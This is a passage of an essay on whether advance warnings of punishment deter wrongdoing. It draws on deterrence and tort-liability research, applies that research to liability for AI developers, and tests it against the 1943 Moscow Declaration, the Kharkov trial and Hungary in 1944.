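# Does announcing punishment in advance deter? The 1943 Moscow warning, Nuremberg, and liability for AI developers and operators

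## How an announced punishment is supposed to change conduct

An advance warning is a public statement that anyone who later engages in certain conduct will be held responsible for it. On 1 November 1943, Franklin Roosevelt, Winston Churchill and Joseph Stalin issued one to Germany. In their Declaration on Atrocities (the Moscow Declaration), they announced that Germans who committed atrocities would stand trial in the countries where they had committed them, and that the Allies would punish the major criminals by joint decision. Legislatures do something similar when they pass a statute that makes companies liable for harm from a stated date.

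Deterrence means refraining from an act, or doing less of it, because of an expected penalty. Whether announcing a punishment in advance deters people bears on a current dispute about artificial intelligence. Developers (the companies that build AI models) and operators (the companies or people that put the models to use) may cause harm on a scale that liability law has rarely had to deal with. Would they take more care if governments told them now that they would have to pay for that harm?

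### The expected penalty

Gary Becker gave deterrence theory its standard economic form in *Crime and Punishment* (1974). In his account, a person offends when the gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the size of the punishment multiplied by the chance, as he sees it, of having to bear it. When a punishment has only been announced, that chance depends on several things happening in turn.

expected penalty = chance that the threatener will have the power to punish × chance of identification and capture × chance of conviction × penalty × discount for delay

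Each chance assumes that the earlier links have held. For example, an official might see a 50% chance that his side will lose the war, a 40% chance that the victors would then find him, and a 50% chance that a court would then convict him. Multiplied together, these give a 10% chance of punishment, so a threatened sentence of twenty years has the same expected value as a certain sentence of two, before any discount for delay. Criminologists can usually ignore the first link because a government that passes a criminal law already commands the police, whereas a wartime coalition must first win the war.

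Delay reduces the figure further. At an interest rate of 5%, a fine of $100 million due in ten years costs about $61 million today. Tort cases, in which injured people sue for damages, can take several years or even decades from filing to final judgment, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). This reasoning applies less clearly to prison because, as the criminologist Daniel Nagin points out in *Deterrence*, a person may rationally want to get a non-monetary punishment over with.

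All these quantities are the actor's own estimates. The psychologist Tom Tyler, in *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024), separates the true risk of punishment from the perceived risk and concludes that behaviour mostly follows the perceived one. An announcement alone can therefore affect behaviour, even if the true risk stays the same. Its effect depends on its credibility, meaning how far the people warned believe that the threatener will carry out the threat, and that belief can fade. Tyler cites H. Laurence Ross's 1982 work on a publicised crackdown on drunk driving. Offences fell at first, but returned to their old level after the public worked out that the real chance of getting caught was still low.

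Whether a threatened punishment deters also depends on what someone gains by offending and loses by obeying. Mears and Stafford (2026) complain in *Deterrence* that researchers seldom measure the losses from obeying. A soldier may face punishment from his own side for refusing an order. A company that holds back a product may lose the market to a rival. An expected penalty large enough to stop someone with an easy alternative may not deter the soldier or the company.

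### Why certainty usually matters more than severity

In the formula, doubling the sentence raises the expected penalty exactly as much as doubling the chance of conviction, but people do not seem to respond equally to the two. Tyler ranks perceived certainty as the strongest deterrent, followed by speed and then severity. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017), a review of the economic research, found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions. Nagin limits the claim about certainty to the certainty of apprehension.

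In a randomised trial that Nagin describes, David Weisburd and colleagues tested ways of getting people to pay overdue court fines, and found that the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail worked very well. By contrast, under California's "three strikes" law, people with two qualifying convictions face 25 years or more in prison for a third. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people with two strikes to similar offenders who had narrowly avoided a second, and found that arrest rates were about 20% lower among those with two, a real but modest effect for so severe a threat.

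Several things may explain the gap. A person who is arrested can lose his job and his family's good opinion whatever sentence follows, so part of the penalty comes with capture. Each added year also seems to deter less as sentences get longer. Finally, Tyler reports Raymond Paternoster's suggestion that a risk below roughly 30% has little or no influence, and the imaginary official above faces only one chance in ten.

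The evidence for ranking certainty above severity has limits. Mears and Stafford, who wrote the most recent of these assessments, think that criminologists know little about when legal sanctions deter. They argue that every punishment has some certainty, severity and speed, so a study that isolates one shows its effect only at the levels the other two happened to have. Severity might begin to matter once certainty passes a threshold. The ranking also comes largely from research on ordinary crime in places with working courts. A company with lawyers and accountants may come closer to multiplying the chance of a penalty by its size, in which case a bigger penalty could make up for a smaller chance of paying it, at least until the penalty exceeds what the company owns.

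### Three kinds of announcement

An announcement can change the size of a penalty or the perceived chance of incurring it. A promise to enforce existing law is meant to change only the perceived chance. The cleanest evidence on such promises comes from letters to taxpayers, because tax authorities can choose at random who gets one. One Argentine municipality wrote to tell people what a late debt of 1,000 pesos would cost them in arrears by the end of the year, and that it could take legal action. *Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2024) pooled dozens of trials of such letters. About a quarter of taxpayers complied without any letter. A plain reminder added 2.7 percentage points, and a warning about enforcement added another 3.2. The effect was strongest in the very short run, and the paper found signs that researchers had reported favourable results selectively, so the true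 effect is probably smaller.

AI developers are already subject to law of this sort. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, American tort law puts everyone under a general duty to take reasonable care. A developer that fails to take such care is liable for negligence if the failure causes harm. In limited circumstances, courts also impose strict liability, which requires defendants to pay for harm they caused however careful they were. So a government that merely announced that AI companies can be sued would be sending something like the tax letter.

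A new law with a future starting date changes the penalty itself. Young offenders in most American states face a similar change on a smaller scale, because they know in advance that adult courts, with their heavier sentences, will take over on the day they come of age. David Lee and Justin McCrary, whose work Nagin reviews, looked for a sudden drop in offending at 18 in Florida records and found no drop they could distinguish from zero. Randi Hjalmarsson found that young men at that age raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points, but she found no convincing change in what they reported doing. Teenagers are perhaps the least likely to respond to a law with a future starting date, and companies the most likely. Such a date also gives anyone who can finish the dangerous act before it arrives a reason to hurry.

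The most doubtful announcement is a threat to punish acts that are not yet unlawful. Carrying it out means punishing someone for an act that was not an offence when he did it, which is called retroactive punishment. The threat may not deter him, because he can reasonably expect a court to refuse to convict. A prior warning meets part of the objection to retroactive punishment, since he can no longer say that nobody told him, but it does not make a head of government's statement a law. The distinction between existing and retroactive law is less clear in tort, because judges make most tort law while deciding cases. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little or no case law on companies that build general-purpose AI models, so a developer may learn what "reasonable care" required only after the accident.

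### How a warning fails or backfires

Threats can also increase offending. Van Rooij, Kuiper and Piquero (2025), in *How Legal Punishment Affects Crime*, count thirteen ways in which punishment may influence offending, eight of them by increasing it, though they describe the evidence on many of the thirteen as mixed. Four failures matter most for advance warnings, and the formula helps show where each occurs.

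An announced punishment deters a further crime only if that crime would add to the penalty the actor already expects. A man who expects to hang for what he did last year faces no added penalty for another crime. Economists call the deterrent effect of the added penalty marginal deterrence, and George Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974) is the classic treatment. A warning issued halfway through a campaign of atrocities has this problem unless it offers something to those who stop.

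Someone threatened with punishment may hide the evidence. This takes little effort and lowers the chance of capture and conviction, but where the evidence is a witness, it can mean another murder. Tyler treats detectability as one of the conditions for deterrence, since income is hard to conceal when employers withhold tax from wages but easier to conceal in a cash economy. Faced with the threat of liability, a company's managers might stop writing down what their safety tests show, and then nobody would have the information needed to prevent the harm.

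A leader who expects to be prosecuted after surrendering may fight on to avoid trial, since each month he holds out keeps down the chance that his enemies will ever capture him. Companies can try to avoid liability by lobbying against the statute, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that industry groups have long taken part in American campaigns to change tort law. The resistance may also be psychological. Braithwaite (2018) argues that threats sometimes provoke defiance, and that under most conditions defiance outweighs deterrence.

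The last failure is that the actor is judgment-proof, meaning he owns too little to pay the damages a court could award. The economist Steven Shavell, in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), showed that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that leaves him liable for $100,000 the same as one that leaves him liable for $30,000, because he would lose $30,000 either way. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish this from the "disappearing defendant", who is never brought to court. Better investigators might catch a disappearing defendant, but catching a judgment-proof one doesn't make him able to pay.

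### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a certain AI model has a 0.1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and that its maker has $50 billion. Suppose also that the courts work perfectly, so that if the harm occurs, the company will certainly have to pay immediately.

The expected harm is 0.001 × $500 billion, or $500 million. The company's expected liability is 0.001 × $50 billion, or $50 million, because it cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose an engineer proposes a precaution that costs $100 million and removes the risk entirely. The precaution is worthwhile for society because it avoids $500 million of expected harm, but it would save the company only $50 million, so a company that considers only its own finances will refuse.

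Raising the announced penalty does not help, because the company cannot pay more than its assets. Even under a fully credible threat of $5 trillion in damages, its expected liability would still be $50 million. In Shavell's terms, the socially optimal level of care *x* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident given that care and *L* is the loss. Under strict liability, a risk-neutral company whose assets *y* are smaller than *L* instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. Here the company would need at least $100 billion in assets for the precaution to be worth its cost.

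Shavell also found that negligence can do better than strict liability in this situation. Suppose the precaution in the example instead cost $40 million and only halved the risk. Under strict liability, the company would decline to take it, because it would be spending $40 million to save $25 million. Under a negligence rule that requires this precaution, the company would take it, because the same $40 million would free it from all liability and save the full $50 million.

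Shavell considers remedies including compulsory insurance, minimum assets, safety regulation and criminal penalties. Insurance makes the company bear the expected loss through its premium, but coverage may make the company less careful if insurers cannot observe how much care it takes. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, says insurers will usually cover at most about $10 billion, a fiftieth of the harm in the example. He proposes heavy punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have gone much worse, while the company can still pay.

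### What would count as evidence

Showing that a warning deterred anyone requires evidence of a change in conduct. Speeches and compliance manuals do not count as one, and recorded offences may fall only because offenders conceal them better. The change should also come after the actors learned of the threat and believed it, which may happen well after the threat is published or well before a law takes effect.

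A test of deterrence also needs a comparison group of similar people whom the warning did not reach or to whom it did not apply. Nagin describes how Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig tested Project Exile, a programme in Richmond, Virginia, that sent felons caught with guns to federal court, where they faced much longer sentences. They compared the city's gun homicides with those of other cities with similar earlier trends, and arrests of adults for homicide with arrests of juveniles. They concluded that the threat had no apparent deterrent effect.

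The hardest part of testing deterrence is ruling out other explanations. Nagin writes that early studies of prison and crime could not establish whether punishment was changing crime rates or the reverse. A more recent difficulty arises with "focused deterrence", the street-level practice closest to a Moscow-style warning. The authorities tell a small number of very active offenders directly what will happen if they continue. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database, a review of 24 studies found a significant fall in crime relative to comparison areas. But the programmes also offer these offenders social services and enlist their neighbours, so the result cannot be credited to the threat alone.

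No one can run a randomised experiment in a world war, and few of the historical or corporate cases provide evidence nearly as strong as the tax letters. A perpetrator who stops killing during a war may have stopped because he read the warning or because he lost the territory. His own account is weak evidence, because a man on trial has good reason to say that he heeded a warning he ignored, or that he never heard it.

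## The Moscow warning of November 1943 and German conduct afterwards

Allied governments had been threatening Germans with punishment for almost two years before the Moscow Declaration, and the killing had grown far worse in that time. Anyone who read the new warning could already see that the earlier ones had achieved little.

### The warnings of 1942

On 13 January 1942, eight governments in exile and the Free French met at St James's Palace in London and declared the punishment of war crimes one of their principal war aims. They promised to punish both those who ordered the crimes and those who carried them out, through organised justice. The threat was weak because German forces held all or part of every signatory's country, and Britain, which still had an army in the field, sent only observers.

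Roosevelt took up the idea on 21 August that year, warning that the occupiers would one day have to answer in courts of law in the countries they were oppressing. Churchill put the same principle into his draft fourteen months later. On 7 October Roosevelt promised American help with a commission to investigate war crimes. But he also ruled out mass reprisals and spoke of punishing the ringleaders, which could have reassured an ordinary policeman in a firing squad.

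On 17 December 1942, eleven Allied governments and the French National Committee condemned the extermination of the Jews and promised retribution. British officials wrote most of the text and American and Soviet diplomats edited it, according to *'Cold-Blooded Extermination'*, an essay by the historian Jason Dawsey for the National WWII Museum. The governments named none of the killing centres, put the dead at "many hundreds of thousands" and offered no plan of rescue. By then the Germans had murdered at least 430,000 people at Belzec, in occupied Poland, and had ended the killing there. Dawsey thinks the promise of retribution had some value, though the Allies could not carry it out soon.

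He also quotes an estimate by another historian, Waitman Wade Beorn, that 75% to 80% of the Jews who would die in the Holocaust were still alive in the spring of 1942, and that about the same share were dead eleven months later. So the worst of the killing came after the St James's Palace declaration, and much of it after Roosevelt's statements.

### A warning heard in Poland

At least one senior German had heard the threats. Hans Frank ran the General Government, the part of occupied Poland under German civilian rule that Germany had not formally annexed. In January 1943 he told colleagues that everyone present was on Roosevelt's list of war criminals, and said, "I have the honor of being Number One." American prosecutors printed the remark in Nazi Conspiracy and Aggression's *Individual Responsibility of Defendants* (1946), and a transcript from the Nuremberg Trials Project dates the diary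 entry to 25 January. Frank was therefore responding to the warnings of 1942, since the Moscow Declaration came nine months after his remark.

He concluded that he and his colleagues were "duty bound to hold together", since they had become accomplices in the eyes of history. Spartacus Educational's *Hans Frank* reproduces a longer version of the passage, in which he first tells them not to be squeamish about the shooting of 17,000 people.

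Frank had evidently understood the threat, and he used it to argue for loyalty. He told his subordinates that if they were all going to hang, none of them had anything to gain by breaking away. This is the failure of marginal deterrence again, except that here an official was using it to persuade others. His argument is easy to make when a threat covers a whole group without distinction.

This is only one remark, and Frank may have been showing off to his audience. His defence lawyer, Alfred Seidl, told the Nuremberg court that several of the diary passages chosen by the prosecution gave a different impression when read at greater length. Still, the remark is better evidence than anything Frank said after his capture, because he made it in January 1943, when he was not defending himself in court.

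### What the three leaders threatened

Churchill wrote the first draft of the Moscow Declaration, and Stalin received it on 13 October 1943. The draft and the Soviet reply appear in Stalin's *Correspondence with Winston S. Churchill and Clement R. Attlee* (2010). On 25 October the deputy foreign minister, Andrei Vyshinsky, gave the British and American ambassadors four amendments. JTA's *Moscow Parley Pledges Allies Will Demand German War Criminals as Armistice Condition* reported that the three governments released the final text simultaneously in Washington, London and Moscow.

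Roosevelt's *Joint Statement with Churchill and Stalin on Atrocities* (1943), the published version of the warning, explains the timing in its opening paragraph. Allied armies were recovering occupied territory, and the leaders believed that the retreating Germans were "redoubling their ruthless cruelties". In 1942 a German official could reasonably have expected never to face an Allied court. After Stalingrad, with the Red Army moving west, he had to take the prospect of defeat more seriously, which made the warning more credible.

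The threat covered "German officers and men" and members of the Nazi Party who were responsible for atrocities or had taken "a consenting part" in them. It reached much further down than the ringleaders Roosevelt had threatened, to the private soldier and perhaps to the official who merely agreed. It did not cover Hungarians, Romanians or local collaborators. The leaders did not mention Jews. The victims they listed were French, Dutch, Belgian and Norwegian hostages, Cretan peasants, Italian officers, and the people of Poland and the Soviet Union. A guard at a camp for Jewish labourers could have counted his prisoners among the people of Poland, but the leaders had not said so explicitly.

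Suspects would go back to the countries where they had committed their crimes, which would judge them under local law. This eased the problem of retroactive punishment, since murder was already a crime in Poland and France when the Germans committed it. Some of the problem remained, because the leaders also referred to the laws of governments that did not yet exist.

The handover was to happen when the Allies granted an armistice to a future German government. This was hard to reconcile with the demand for unconditional surrender that Roosevelt and Churchill had announced in January 1943. The timing also gave anyone who expected to be on a list a personal reason to prevent an armistice.

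The leaders promised that the liberated countries would compile lists of suspects "in all possible detail". This was meant to make identification seem likely, but the Allies had barely any organization for carrying it out. Allied representatives had met in London on 20 October, without Soviet participation, to set up a war crimes commission. In late December the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, still described it as a body that had not officially met.

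The declaration then warned Germans who had not yet taken part in atrocities to "beware lest they join the ranks of the guilty", whom the Allies would pursue "to the uttermost ends of the earth". Churchill's draft had also promised to bring the guilty back regardless of expense, but the Soviet government struck that out. The warning was clear enough for someone who had not yet killed anyone, but it offered killers no inducement to stop, not even a hint that a court might take stopping into account.

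The most important Soviet amendment concerned the regime's leaders. Churchill had only set aside "major criminals" whose offences had no particular location. Vyshinsky added that the Allied governments would punish them by joint decision, and a version of his wording went into the final text. The Soviets thus contributed the threat against Frank's superiors, which became the basis for the Nuremberg tribunal. The Allied leaders wrote "punished" and left open whether there would be a trial.

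Not everyone read the same text. *The Kharkov Trials and After*, an Auckland Star editorial of 23 December 1943, quoted the passage on the shooting of Italian officers as referring to Polish officers. This was unfortunate because the Soviet secret police had murdered Polish officers at Katyn in 1940, and German propagandists had been publicising the mass graves since April. A German who believed them could say that one of the three signatories had committed the same crime that all three were threatening to punish.

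### Churchill's forecast

Churchill told Stalin he believed the warning would make some Germans "shy of being mixed up in the butcheries" now that they knew they would lose. He thought that many might "develop moral scruples" if they expected to be judged in the place where they had committed their crimes. He also had a military reason for the warning, since German terror put an extra burden on the Allied armies. His claim that the warning would affect some people at the margin is a modest and sensible version of deterrence theory.

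His only evidence was that a "threat of reprisals about the Poles" had, he wrote, already led the Germans to treat the population of Poland less severely. He did not identify the threat, but he may have meant the statement of 30 August 1943, in which the British and American governments condemned the emptying of Polish villages in the Lublin region and promised to punish those responsible.

German policy towards the Poles did soften in one respect at about that time. In the diary extracts that Seidl read at Nuremberg, Frank told a meeting on food on 26 May 1943 that feeding the Poles was the first problem to tackle. Later that year he announced that they would receive better rations from 1 September. But Frank was already pressing for better rations three months before the August statement, because he wanted Poles to work and keep quiet. In a report to Hitler of 19 June, which survives as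 *Extract from report of Hans Frank to Hitler re situation in Poland* (1943), he complained that German measures had badly damaged the attitude of the entire Polish people. He listed hunger among workers as the first cause, noting that most of them were working for German interests, and also included mass arrests and mass shootings by the police.

Seidl chose those extracts to make his client look humane, so they probably exaggerate the improvement. In other respects German rule became harsher. On 2 October 1943 Frank signed a decree that let summary police courts impose the death penalty for almost any act against German rule. Within days of Churchill's message, German police were shooting prisoners in the streets of Warsaw and putting up posters naming the dead.

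So the Polish precedent does not hold up. Even if Churchill had been right about it, a threat of reprisals differs from a threat of trial. A government can carry out reprisals within days, during the war, but the men named in the Moscow Declaration would face a court only after their side had lost.

### The Lublin shootings

At dawn on 3 November 1943, two days after the Allies published the warning, SS and police units surrounded the labour camps at Trawniki and Poniatowa, in the Lublin district of occupied Poland. They took the Jewish prisoners out in groups and shot them in pits. At the Majdanek camp, outside the city of Lublin, they separated the Jews from the other prisoners and shot them in trenches. The Germans called this Operation Harvest Festival. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had ordered the murder of the district's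 remaining 45,000 Jewish forced labourers. Yad Vashem's *Erntefest* puts the number of prisoners at 15,000 in Poniatowa and between 8,000 and 10,000 in Trawniki, and reports that the killing lasted several days.

Although the dates are close, the massacre was not Germany's answer to the warning. Himmler ordered it before the declaration was published. Prisoners at the Sobibor killing centre revolted on 14 October, the day after Stalin received Churchill's draft. Himmler gave the order almost immediately afterwards, according to the Holocaust Historical Society's *Aktion Erntefest*. The Jewish Foundation for the Righteous dates the preparations to the end of October. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Operation Harvest Festival* attributes the order to Himmler's fear of more uprisings like those at Sobibor, Treblinka and the Warsaw and Bialystok ghettos.

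For the same reason, the shootings do not show that the warning provoked the Germans into killing witnesses, or that Himmler considered the threat and dismissed it.

Between the evening of 1 November and the morning of 3 November, nobody with the power to cancel the operation did so. Jakob Sporrenberg, the SS and police leader who supervised it, had only recently taken up his post. It is unclear whether he had heard of the Declaration, and two days was very little time for a foreign announcement to spread through an SS command. He would also have had to defy Himmler to cancel the operation. The massacre is therefore a fair test only of whether a warning could halt an operation already under way within forty-eight hours, which hardly anyone would have expected.

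### Later killings and the destruction of evidence

The next eighteen months are a better test, because the warning had had time to spread. German forces kept committing the kinds of crime the leaders had described. In March 1944 they shot 335 men and boys in the Ardeatine Caves near Rome, in reprisal for a partisan attack. That month the Gestapo also shot fifty Allied airmen who had escaped from a prison camp. In June, Waffen-SS soldiers killed more than 600 people in the French village of Oradour-sur-Glane.

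As the front approached, the SS marched prisoners out of the concentration camps. More than 50,000 left the Auschwitz camps in January 1945, and guards shot many who could not keep up. On 13 April 1945, near the German town of Gardelegen, guards and local helpers drove about a thousand prisoners into a barn and set fire to it. American troops arrived the next day or the day after. The men who lit that fire must have known they were likely to be captured.

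Fear of trial may have made some of these crimes worse. Surviving prisoners could testify, and SS commanders did not want them to fall into Allied hands alive. But the commanders also wanted the prisoners' labour, and Himmler hoped to bargain with some of them. Guards were also following evacuation orders in a collapsing army that was executing its own deserters. Nobody can tell from the deaths alone how much each of these factors contributed.

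The destruction of evidence is easier to date, and most of the chronology suggests that the Moscow Declaration did not cause it. In the summer of 1942 an SS unit under Paul Blobel began digging up mass graves and burning the bodies. The Germans dismantled Treblinka after the prisoners' revolt of August 1943 and Sobibor after the revolt in October, according to JewishGen. Both decisions came before the Declaration. The threats of 1942 may have encouraged this work, but the German government was hiding mass murder from its victims and from neutral countries, which was reason enough to destroy the graves. When the SS blew up the remaining gas chambers at Auschwitz in January 1945, they were continuing a practice more than two years old.

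### The Kharkov trial and the German counter-threat

The Soviet government began trying captured Germans before any armistice. From 15 to 18 December 1943, a military tribunal in Kharkov, a Ukrainian city that the Red Army had retaken in August, tried three Germans and a Soviet citizen who had driven for the Gestapo. The Germans were Wilhelm Langheld of the army, Reinhard Retzlaff of the police and Hans Ritz of the SS. All four defendants admitted taking part in murders, including killings in vans fitted out to gas people. Their lawyers pleaded that the men had followed orders. The tribunal rejected this defence and sentenced all four to death. They were hanged in the city square the next day.

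It was the first public trial of Germans by any of the Allies, according to Bazyler and Gold in *The Judicialization of International Atrocity Crimes*, though Soviet courts had already tried captured Germans and had them shot with little publicity. Most of the victims were Jews, but the court called them only Soviet citizens. Bazyler and Gold describe the proceedings as a typical Stalinist show trial, with the verdict settled in advance, but grant that the Soviets partly succeeded in imitating a Western trial. *Can History repeat itself?*, from the Ukrainian human-rights initiative Tribunal for Putin, treats the hearings more as a means of putting pressure on Stalin's allies than as an act of justice.

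The trial had value as a signal because four men were dead within seven weeks of the warning, and Germans could no longer assume that they would be safe until the war ended. The defendants could not have heeded the Declaration, since they committed their crimes before it was issued.

German soldiers' existing expectations of the Soviets weakened the threat. Early in the war, the Soviets most often executed captured Germans without trial, according to *Judicial and Extra-Judicial Punishment and Acts of Retribution*. A soldier who expects to die on capture whatever he has done gains nothing by refusing to join a massacre. A threat can deter him only if he also believes the innocent will be spared, and a court with a predetermined verdict gave him little reason to believe that.

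The Soviets were also careless about publicizing the law. They punished such crimes under a decree of 19 April 1943, which had introduced death by hanging. Almost a year later, Ambassador Harriman reported in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Harriman) to the Secretary of State* that the American embassy in Moscow had still not managed to obtain a copy. After the Kharkov trial, the Soviets held no more public trials of this kind for some time.

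The German government replied on 22 December with an official statement, carried by its news agency, that German military courts would soon deal with British and American prisoners because Roosevelt and Churchill were associated with the trials. New Zealand newspapers printed the text the same week, including in a report held by Papers Past, *Reprisals Hint*. According to the Bay of Plenty Times' *The Kharkov Trial* (1943), German officials said that they expected Soviet brutality, but that a trial based on principles agreed by the three leaders was a different matter. By signing a common warning, Roosevelt and Churchill had given Germany an excuse to threaten British and American prisoners over a trial that neither leader had arranged.

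The German Foreign Office told the German public about the hangings as well. It called the charges mad and stupid, and said the Soviets were torturing prisoners to make them sign appeals. This spread news of the trial to many more people than Allied radio could have reached, but presented it as a story of enemy cruelty. Frank had used Roosevelt's threats in much the same way.

Britain made no official comment. *No Notification*, a dispatch of 23 December in Papers Past, cites the *Daily Express*, which expected the Allies to avoid reprisals in kind and to tell Berlin that anyone who took part in such trials would count as a war criminal. The newspaper suspected that Germany was using Kharkov as a pretext to retaliate for air raids. The threatened trials do not seem to have taken place. However, Germany had a strong reason to hold back regardless of war crimes courts, because Britain and the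 United States also held German prisoners.

Meanwhile, the Office of War Information, the government's propaganda agency, wanted US radio to "keep alive" the message that enemy personnel would face trial and could not plead superior orders. The government refused to approve this. Hull explained in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Winant)* that the War Department did not want a publicity campaign based on Kharkov at that time, and he instructed the embassy in London to take the same line with the British.

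Hull gave no reason for the department's view. The Office of the Historian's *The trial and sentencing of German war criminals and Russian accomplices* lists his telegram between messages of 21 and 24 December, so he may have sent it just before or just after the German threat became known. Fear for American prisoners is the natural explanation, but the telegram does not prove it. Whatever the reason, the United States had decided to limit its public statements within two months of signing a warning that could work only if Germans heard it.

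### The leaflet of April 1945

The Allies' most precise warning came sixteen months later. On 23 April 1945, Allied aircraft began dropping a leaflet over the parts of Germany still in German hands. Its text, in Truman, Churchill and Stalin's *Warning to Germany* (1945), told camp commandants, guards, the Gestapo and anyone else in charge of Allied prisoners that they were individually responsible for those prisoners' safety and could not pass that responsibility to someone else. The Allies would punish anyone who mistreated a prisoner or allowed others to do so.

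This warning corrected several faults in the Moscow Declaration. A guard who picked it up knew that it applied to him, which people he had to protect, and that he could also be punished for standing by. It covered what he did from that day on, whatever he had done before. He had good reason to believe it, because Allied troops were perhaps a few days' march away. Capture was likely and punishment would follow soon after the offence, so in theory a warning should work best under these conditions.

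Its coverage still had a gap. The leaders referred to Allied prisoners of war, internees and deported citizens of the United Nations, the wartime name for the alliance. Taken literally, this wording left out German and Hungarian Jews.

Three days after the first leaflets fell, the SS marched about 7,000 prisoners south from the Dachau concentration camp, and many of them died on the way. Other guards ran away. They could then no longer hurt prisoners, but even without the leaflets they would have had reason to flee the approaching army to avoid capture. By late April, most of the people such a leaflet might have protected were already free or dead.

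### Men who held back or wanted an alibi

Some Germans did change their conduct as defeat came closer. The Auckland Star reported in its editorial on Kharkov that officials and camp commanders, seeing what was coming, had lately shown Allied prisoners "much more consideration". This is about the closest contemporary evidence for Churchill's forecast. But the writer was in New Zealand, gave no example or source, and attributed the change to the prospect of defeat. Three months after the editorial, the Gestapo murdered the fifty airmen.

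In February 1944 a diplomat suggested to Frank an amnesty for Poles whom the Germans had sent to Auschwitz for trivial offences and held there for months. The prosecutors' extracts from his diary record that he agreed to consider one, probably for 1 May, but insisted that the German leadership must not show "any signs of weakness". A few weeks earlier he had told Nazi Party officials that once the war was won, the Poles and Ukrainians could be made into mincemeat for all he cared. If the Moscow warning had frightened him, neither remark shows it. His comment about weakness suggests that public threats can make leniency harder, because an official who relents may look as if he has given in.

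The Holocaust Historical Society's *Hans Frank Interview* reproduces a postwar interview in which Frank, then a prisoner, claimed to an American officer that he had "prevented a good deal". As proof he cited a series of speeches criticising Hitler, which he dated to 1942. Even by his own account, then, he dissented well before the Moscow warning.

Himmler was the most powerful man to change course. On the night of 20 April 1945 he met Norbert Masur, a Swedish representative of the World Jewish Congress, and agreed to release Jewish women from the Ravensbrück concentration camp. At the same time he was trying to arrange a separate peace with the Western Allies. Karl Wolff, the senior SS officer in Italy, had been holding secret surrender talks with American intelligence since March. Both men surely had their own futures in mind, and their negotiations saved lives. But they were bargaining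 with what they still controlled, and the Moscow Declaration had offered them no bargain. They also acted when the war was obviously lost, up to a year and a half after the warning.

### What follows without a comparison group

No large group of German officials did the same work in the same conditions without hearing of the warning, so there is no comparison group. Comparing German conduct before and after November 1943 does not isolate the warning's effect either. In December 1941 Frank counted about 2.5 million Jews in the General Government. In January 1944 he told a press conference that perhaps 100,000 were left. A fall in the number of murders there in 1944 would mainly reflect that the Germans had already killed most of their victims. The Red Army was also taking territory from the Germans, which stopped the killing there whether or not the warning had deterred anyone.

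Comparing groups of victims does not show whether the warning deterred crimes either. Germany generally treated British and American prisoners far better than Soviet ones, but it had done so since 1941, before the warning, and the Allies threatened to punish crimes against both groups. The difference had more to do with racial ideology and with the German prisoners held by the Western Allies.

The course of the war allows a rough test of deterrence. Between late 1943 and the spring of 1945, an Allied victory went from likely to certain, so the expected penalty for a new crime should have risen. If fear of trial had strongly influenced the men who ran the camps and firing squads, they should have become steadily more cautious. Some did at the very end, but the death marches and massacres continued into the last weeks. This makes a large effect on the committed perpetrators hard to believe,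 but does not quite rule it out, because the regime was also punishing disobedience more savagely as it collapsed.

The warning may still have had a small effect on other people, but it would be almost impossible to detect. Churchill had hoped to reach men who had not yet killed anyone. If such a man read the warning and then claimed to be ill on the day of a shooting, or asked for a transfer, he probably told nobody why. Unlike a massacre, which leaves graves and witnesses, his absence would have left at most a line in a personnel file.

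A warning is more likely to have visible results when its recipients can decide to stop a crime and have not yet fully committed themselves to the losing side. These conditions fit the Hungarian government in the summer of 1944 much better than they fit a guard at Majdanek.

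## Hungary in 1944, where a warned government stopped deportations

In July 1944 the regent of Hungary, Admiral Miklós Horthy, stopped the deportation of Jews from his country after more than three months of Allied warnings. By then German and Hungarian officials had deported about 437,000 people, but most of Budapest's Jews were still in the city. Horthy faced several other pressures in the same few weeks, so it is hard to say how much the threat of punishment influenced his decision.

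### Occupation, warning and deportation

Hungary had joined the Axis in 1940. Its government passed anti-Jewish laws, and in 1941 it expelled more than 20,000 Jews to German-held territory, where German units and their collaborators shot most of them. But when Germany asked Hungary in 1942 to deport the rest of its Jews, Horthy and his prime minister, Miklós Kállay, refused. Kállay also tentatively approached the British and Americans about changing sides.

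German troops occupied Hungary on 19 March 1944. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Holocaust in Hungary*, between 760,000 and 780,000 Jews were living there, the largest Jewish population still alive in Europe. The Germans left Horthy in office but made him appoint a compliant prime minister, Döme Sztójay. Andor Jaross became interior minister, with two radical antisemites, László Endre and László Baky, as his state secretaries.

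Roosevelt responded at a press conference on 24 March. His statement (Teaching American History, *Statement on Victims of Nazi Oppression*, 1944) fitted Hungary much better than the Moscow Declaration did. He named the Jews as victims and said that Hitler's forces now threatened those in Hungary with annihilation. He extended the threat of punishment to "functionaries and subordinates" in the satellite countries. He also said that anyone who knowingly took part in deporting Jews to their deaths was as guilty as the executioner, so a Hungarian railway official or gendarme could tell that the warning applied to him. Roosevelt also asked ordinary people to hide the victims and record evidence for later trials.

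The War Refugee Board, which Roosevelt had created in January to rescue victims of persecution, drafted the statement. *Propaganda Versus Genocide* (Halász 2012), a study of the Board's Hungarian campaign, describes how the administration diluted the draft, which had put much more weight on the Jews and on Hungary. The Board had few other tools, because it had no staff in Hungary and legal emigration had almost ended. In a telegram to Secretary of State Cordell Hull, leaders of the American Jewish Committee wrote that fear of post-war retribution was the "only available method" of preventing or reducing the murders (JTA, *American Jewish Committee Asks Roosevelt, Churchill, Stalin to Aid Jews in Hungary*).

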